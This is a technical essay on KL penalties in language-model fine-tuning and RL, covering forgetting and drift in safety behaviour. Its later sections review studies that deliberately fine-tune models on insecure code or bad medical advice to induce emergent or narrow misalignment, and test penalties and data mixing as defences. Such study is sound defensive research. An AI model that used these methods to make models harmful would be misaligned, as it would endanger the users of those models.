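The KL penalty is computed only on training prompts, so it can miss larger changes on other prompts. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its log-odds of answering "yes" are a + b on a training prompt and a + 10b on a prompt outside the training data. A gradient step on the training prompt raises both weights by 0.1. The probability of "yes" then rises from 50% to 55% on the training prompt, a divergence of 0.005 nats, and from 50% to 75% on the other prompt, a divergence of 0.13 nats, which is 26 times as large.

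The penalty also helps because the weights are shared, so pulling a and b back towards zero reduces both changes. How much it helps depends on how much the two kinds of input rely on the same weights. For InstructGPT, even a very large β on users' requests did not restore the reading-comprehension scores that training had lowered.

### Old skills and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on a new task, can predict how much it forgets elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They varied the settings across dozens of runs so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. On six unrelated benchmarks, the GRPO models kept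 nearly all of their earlier performance, while the supervised models lost more as they got better at the new task.

To look for the cause, they built a smaller problem on which they could run training to completion hundreds of times. A three-layer network learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

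| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Best measure of change in the weights | 0.58 |

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from this small network. For the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71, still a strong relationship. On the digits, reverse KL, which an ordinary RLHF penalty uses, predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL.

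Many policies can solve a task perfectly, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same ratio (now 80% and 20%) has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain only the rarer answer leads to an equally accurate policy with a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

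Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy nearest to its starting point. Each update moves the policy towards its own current distribution with the wrong answers removed, so nothing pulls it towards a distant solution. The proof assumes that the set of policies has a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result for a language model.

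Two further experiments support the explanation. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which trained on both correct and wrong answers from a fixed dataset, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the current policy therefore accounted for the difference, rather than learning from wrong answers. On the digits, supervised fine-tuning on labels from the nearest perfect policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

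### A direct test of the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether an explicit penalty adds to this effect. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much performance fell on other tasks. GRPO gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

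This is good evidence that a weak penalty has little to do with why reinforcement learning forgets less, but it is weaker evidence about strong penalties. With rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 is a weak penalty, because it lets the optimal policy multiply the reference model's odds of a correct answer by about 500 million.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their two smallest models, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and the loss on other tasks was 0.52. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct responses that the model wrote before training, and "Llama-70B answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from a much larger model. Losses are in percentage points.

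| Method | Instructions: KL | Loss | Knowledge: KL | Loss | Arithmetic: KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-70B answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

On every task, GRPO produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But similar divergences can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. GRPO reached a divergence of 70.6 on arithmetic with no forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning reached 61.1 on instructions and lost 26.2 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL limit that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

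In the first row, Llama forgot a great deal after training on its own correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment. Those answers are samples from the starting model with the wrong ones removed, and that target caused the least forgetting in the digit experiment. Repeated training on a few fixed samples probably pushes the network past the distribution they came from, so it can forget a lot even when the target is close to the starting model. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting, which fits this explanation.

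### What the starting weights already do

A policy that learns from its own samples tends to stay close to its starting model even at β = 0, so a small KL penalty toward that same model mostly duplicates an existing effect. With rewards of 0 and 1, training without the penalty and training with it as β approaches zero lead, in the ideal case, to the same policy, which is the starting model's distribution conditioned on a correct answer.

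A KL penalty measured from the pretrained model may restore something that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed, but it also pulls a policy initialised from the SFT model away from its starting point. The SFT model is still the natural reference for preserving its current abilities, and the choice of starting weights probably matters more than the penalty.

On-policy training doesn't always keep a model close enough to its starting point to prevent forgetting, as InstructGPT's drops in performance on public benchmarks show. Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one representing old knowledge and the other the new task. Training with the reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first nearly intact, but when the new task was further from the old knowledge, the first curve changed more. In such cases, a KL penalty has more forgetting to prevent, but it also interferes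 more with learning the new task.

### Adding the penalty to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't sample from the current policy, which helps keep a model close to its starting point, so an explicit reference should matter more than it does in reinforcement learning. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, using versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B that had already had safety and preference training. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or programming, with a KL penalty measured from the original model. They then tested behaviour that the training data did not target, such as refusing harmful requests, giving truthful answers and accepting correction. The table covers 112 measurements. A measurement counts as shifted if it clearly moved by more than five percentage points.

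| β | Average change | Shifted measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The penalty halved the average change at the largest β but did little at the smallest. Across all four models in the study, fine-tuning without a penalty had improved about as many kinds of behaviour as it had worsened, and a penalty towards the original model counteracts the improvements as well as the harm.

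Reinforcement learning changed behaviour even less, by an average of 1.53 points across the four models, compared with 4.96 for plain supervised fine-tuning. Elcock and colleagues say their reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of on-policy sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their results suggest that on-policy sampling accounts for much of the difference.

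### How far new behaviour spreads

Developers usually want a skill learned on the training prompts to work on new ones. Lambert reports a test by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate streets from directions such as "north" and then had to follow directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. The test shows a large difference between training methods, but it doesn't show what the reference model contributed. SALSA's outside benchmarks were too ordinary to show this either.

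Sometimes the new behaviour spreads much further than anyone wants. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, asked whether a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent this with a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful examples from one of four fields, using the loss

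L = L_SFT + λ KL(π, π_ref),

where λ plays the role of β and the reference was the original, safe model. Both terms used the same fine-tuning examples. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights (an adapter), so they could get the reference's probabilities by switching the adapter off, without storing a second model.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful, for general questions and for new questions from the training field. Harmful answers within the field represent whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so the ideal result is a low percentage for general questions and a high percentage for questions from the field.

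| λ | Code: general | Code: in the field | Medicine: general | Medicine: in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

With code, λ = 0.03 removed most of the general harm and left the narrow behaviour intact, but no value did both with medicine. Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison, where the penalty removed 92% of the general harm across the four fields but also 46% of the narrow behaviour. It reduced general harm by a similar proportion in a 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty also made answers more coherent. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

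Such percentages should be read with some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their scoring with GPT-4o and found that the scores changed but the methods kept the same ranking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds that emergent misalignment depends on minor features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent improvement.

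### The cost to learning harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also trained on harmless data to see how a default penalty would affect ordinary customers. One task changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, such as using "+" for multiplication. After plain fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three versions with changed symbols. With the penalty, it scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

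This result is worse than we would expect from the loss. Suppose the fine-tuning data always contain a certain token and the reference gives it a probability of one in a thousand. At λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that token a probability above 90%, whichever direction of KL the software uses. The single pass through the data may have been too short. The code may also have scaled the two terms differently, for instance by summing the KL over a response while averaging the supervised loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than λ suggests.

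The penalty did no harm on questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, plain fine-tuning reached 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The penalty therefore doesn't always do harm on unfamiliar tasks. The answers were phrases from the passage, so the reference model may have given the right words a reasonable probability even though it never produced an exact answer. With the changed symbols, by contrast, it gave the ordinary meaning a high probability.

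The cost also appeared in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to solve school mathematics problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 66.3% before training.

| β | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% |

In these tests, mixing harmless examples into the training data worked better than the KL penalty towards the reference model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% harmless examples, leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This removed 95% of the general harm across the four fields, kept the narrow behaviour and did not hinder learning of the changed symbols. However, it produced more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did.

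### Measuring the penalty where behaviour should stay the same

Kaczér and colleagues' penalty acts on the same examples that the customer wants the model to learn, so it opposes the task directly. A penalty on other prompts can avoid this. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, used such a penalty to train a model that misbehaves in a single field. According to an earlier post about the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the supervised loss used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, while the KL penalty compared the policy with the original chat model on advice from other fields.

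With the penalty, harmful answers to general questions fell from about 40% to 0%, while bad advice on medical questions rose from about 60% to 65%. Both groups used the original model as the reference, so the choice of prompts for the penalty can matter more than the choice of reference. However, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour needs protection and collect prompts that cover it.

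When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned again. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is more robust to random changes to the weights. Ordinary training tends to move the model away from the narrow solution, so a developer who fine-tunes further on similar data needs to keep the penalty in place.

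Mixing in good advice from other fields worked badly here, although mixing in ordinary examples had worked well for Kaczér and colleagues. The model became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with less than that it learned neither kind of misbehaviour well. The two groups used different models and chose their harmless examples differently, so their results don't show whether adding harmless data or using a reference model on other prompts is the better safeguard.

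### A reference that is confident and wrong

All these penalties rely on the reference behaving sensibly on the inputs where they apply. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) show how badly training can go when the reference doesn't. They studied simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. The reference was a neural network fitted to an expert's demonstrations. For each situation, it predicted a normal distribution of actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

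Away from the demonstrations, the network should have become less certain. Its predicted spread instead shrank towards zero, because fitting the demonstrations gives a network no reason to be uncertain elsewhere. The KL divergence from the reference to a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

KL(π, π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reference has a standard deviation of σ₀, and their means are 0.5 apart. The KL divergence is 1.6 nats if σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats if it is 0.1 and about 1,300 nats if it is 0.01. When σ₀ is that small, the penalty overwhelms the reward and forces the policy to match the reference on unfamiliar inputs, where the reference is least reliable.

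Rudner and colleagues confirmed that the reference's variance alone can cause this. They fixed its mean actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only the variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients grew enormously, and the policy learned slowly or not at all. Setting a minimum variance didn't help, because the penalty still pulled the policy towards poor actions. Neither rewarding uncertainty when fitting the reference nor averaging several networks prevented the variance from collapsing.

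Their remedy replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from nearby examples and becomes less certain farther from them. The penalty is then strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave every reference the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. The trained policy succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but its success rate never passed 20% with variances from neural networks, including an ensemble. The Gaussian process was slower, taking up to about four times as long per training epoch with 15,000 examples.

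The explosion should be much milder in language models. They choose from a fixed list of tokens, and even a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference adds only about 14 nats, not thousands. Pretraining also covers so much text that few prompts are as unfamiliar to a language model as a new position is to a network trained on 25 demonstrations.

The underlying problem may still apply, since supervised fine-tuning also rewards a network for fitting its examples without teaching it how uncertain to be on other inputs. The changed arithmetic symbols are the closest example here, because the reference was confident in an answer that the new task made wrong. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite failure in imitators, where the reference gives too much probability to actions that people would never take. Raising β makes it harder for the policy to move away from an overconfident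 reference, while lowering β gives the policy more freedom to exploit a reference that overestimates the probability of such actions.

A Gaussian process is an impractical remedy for text because no simple measure of distance captures how unfamiliar a prompt is. A developer could instead reduce β on prompts where the reference model is unreliable. To find these prompts, the developer could collect good responses to several kinds of prompt, including some far from the fine-tuning data, and check how probable those responses are under the reference. If the reference assigns very low probability to good responses and high probability to poor ones of similar length, a KL penalty on those prompts will mostly preserve the reference's mistakes.
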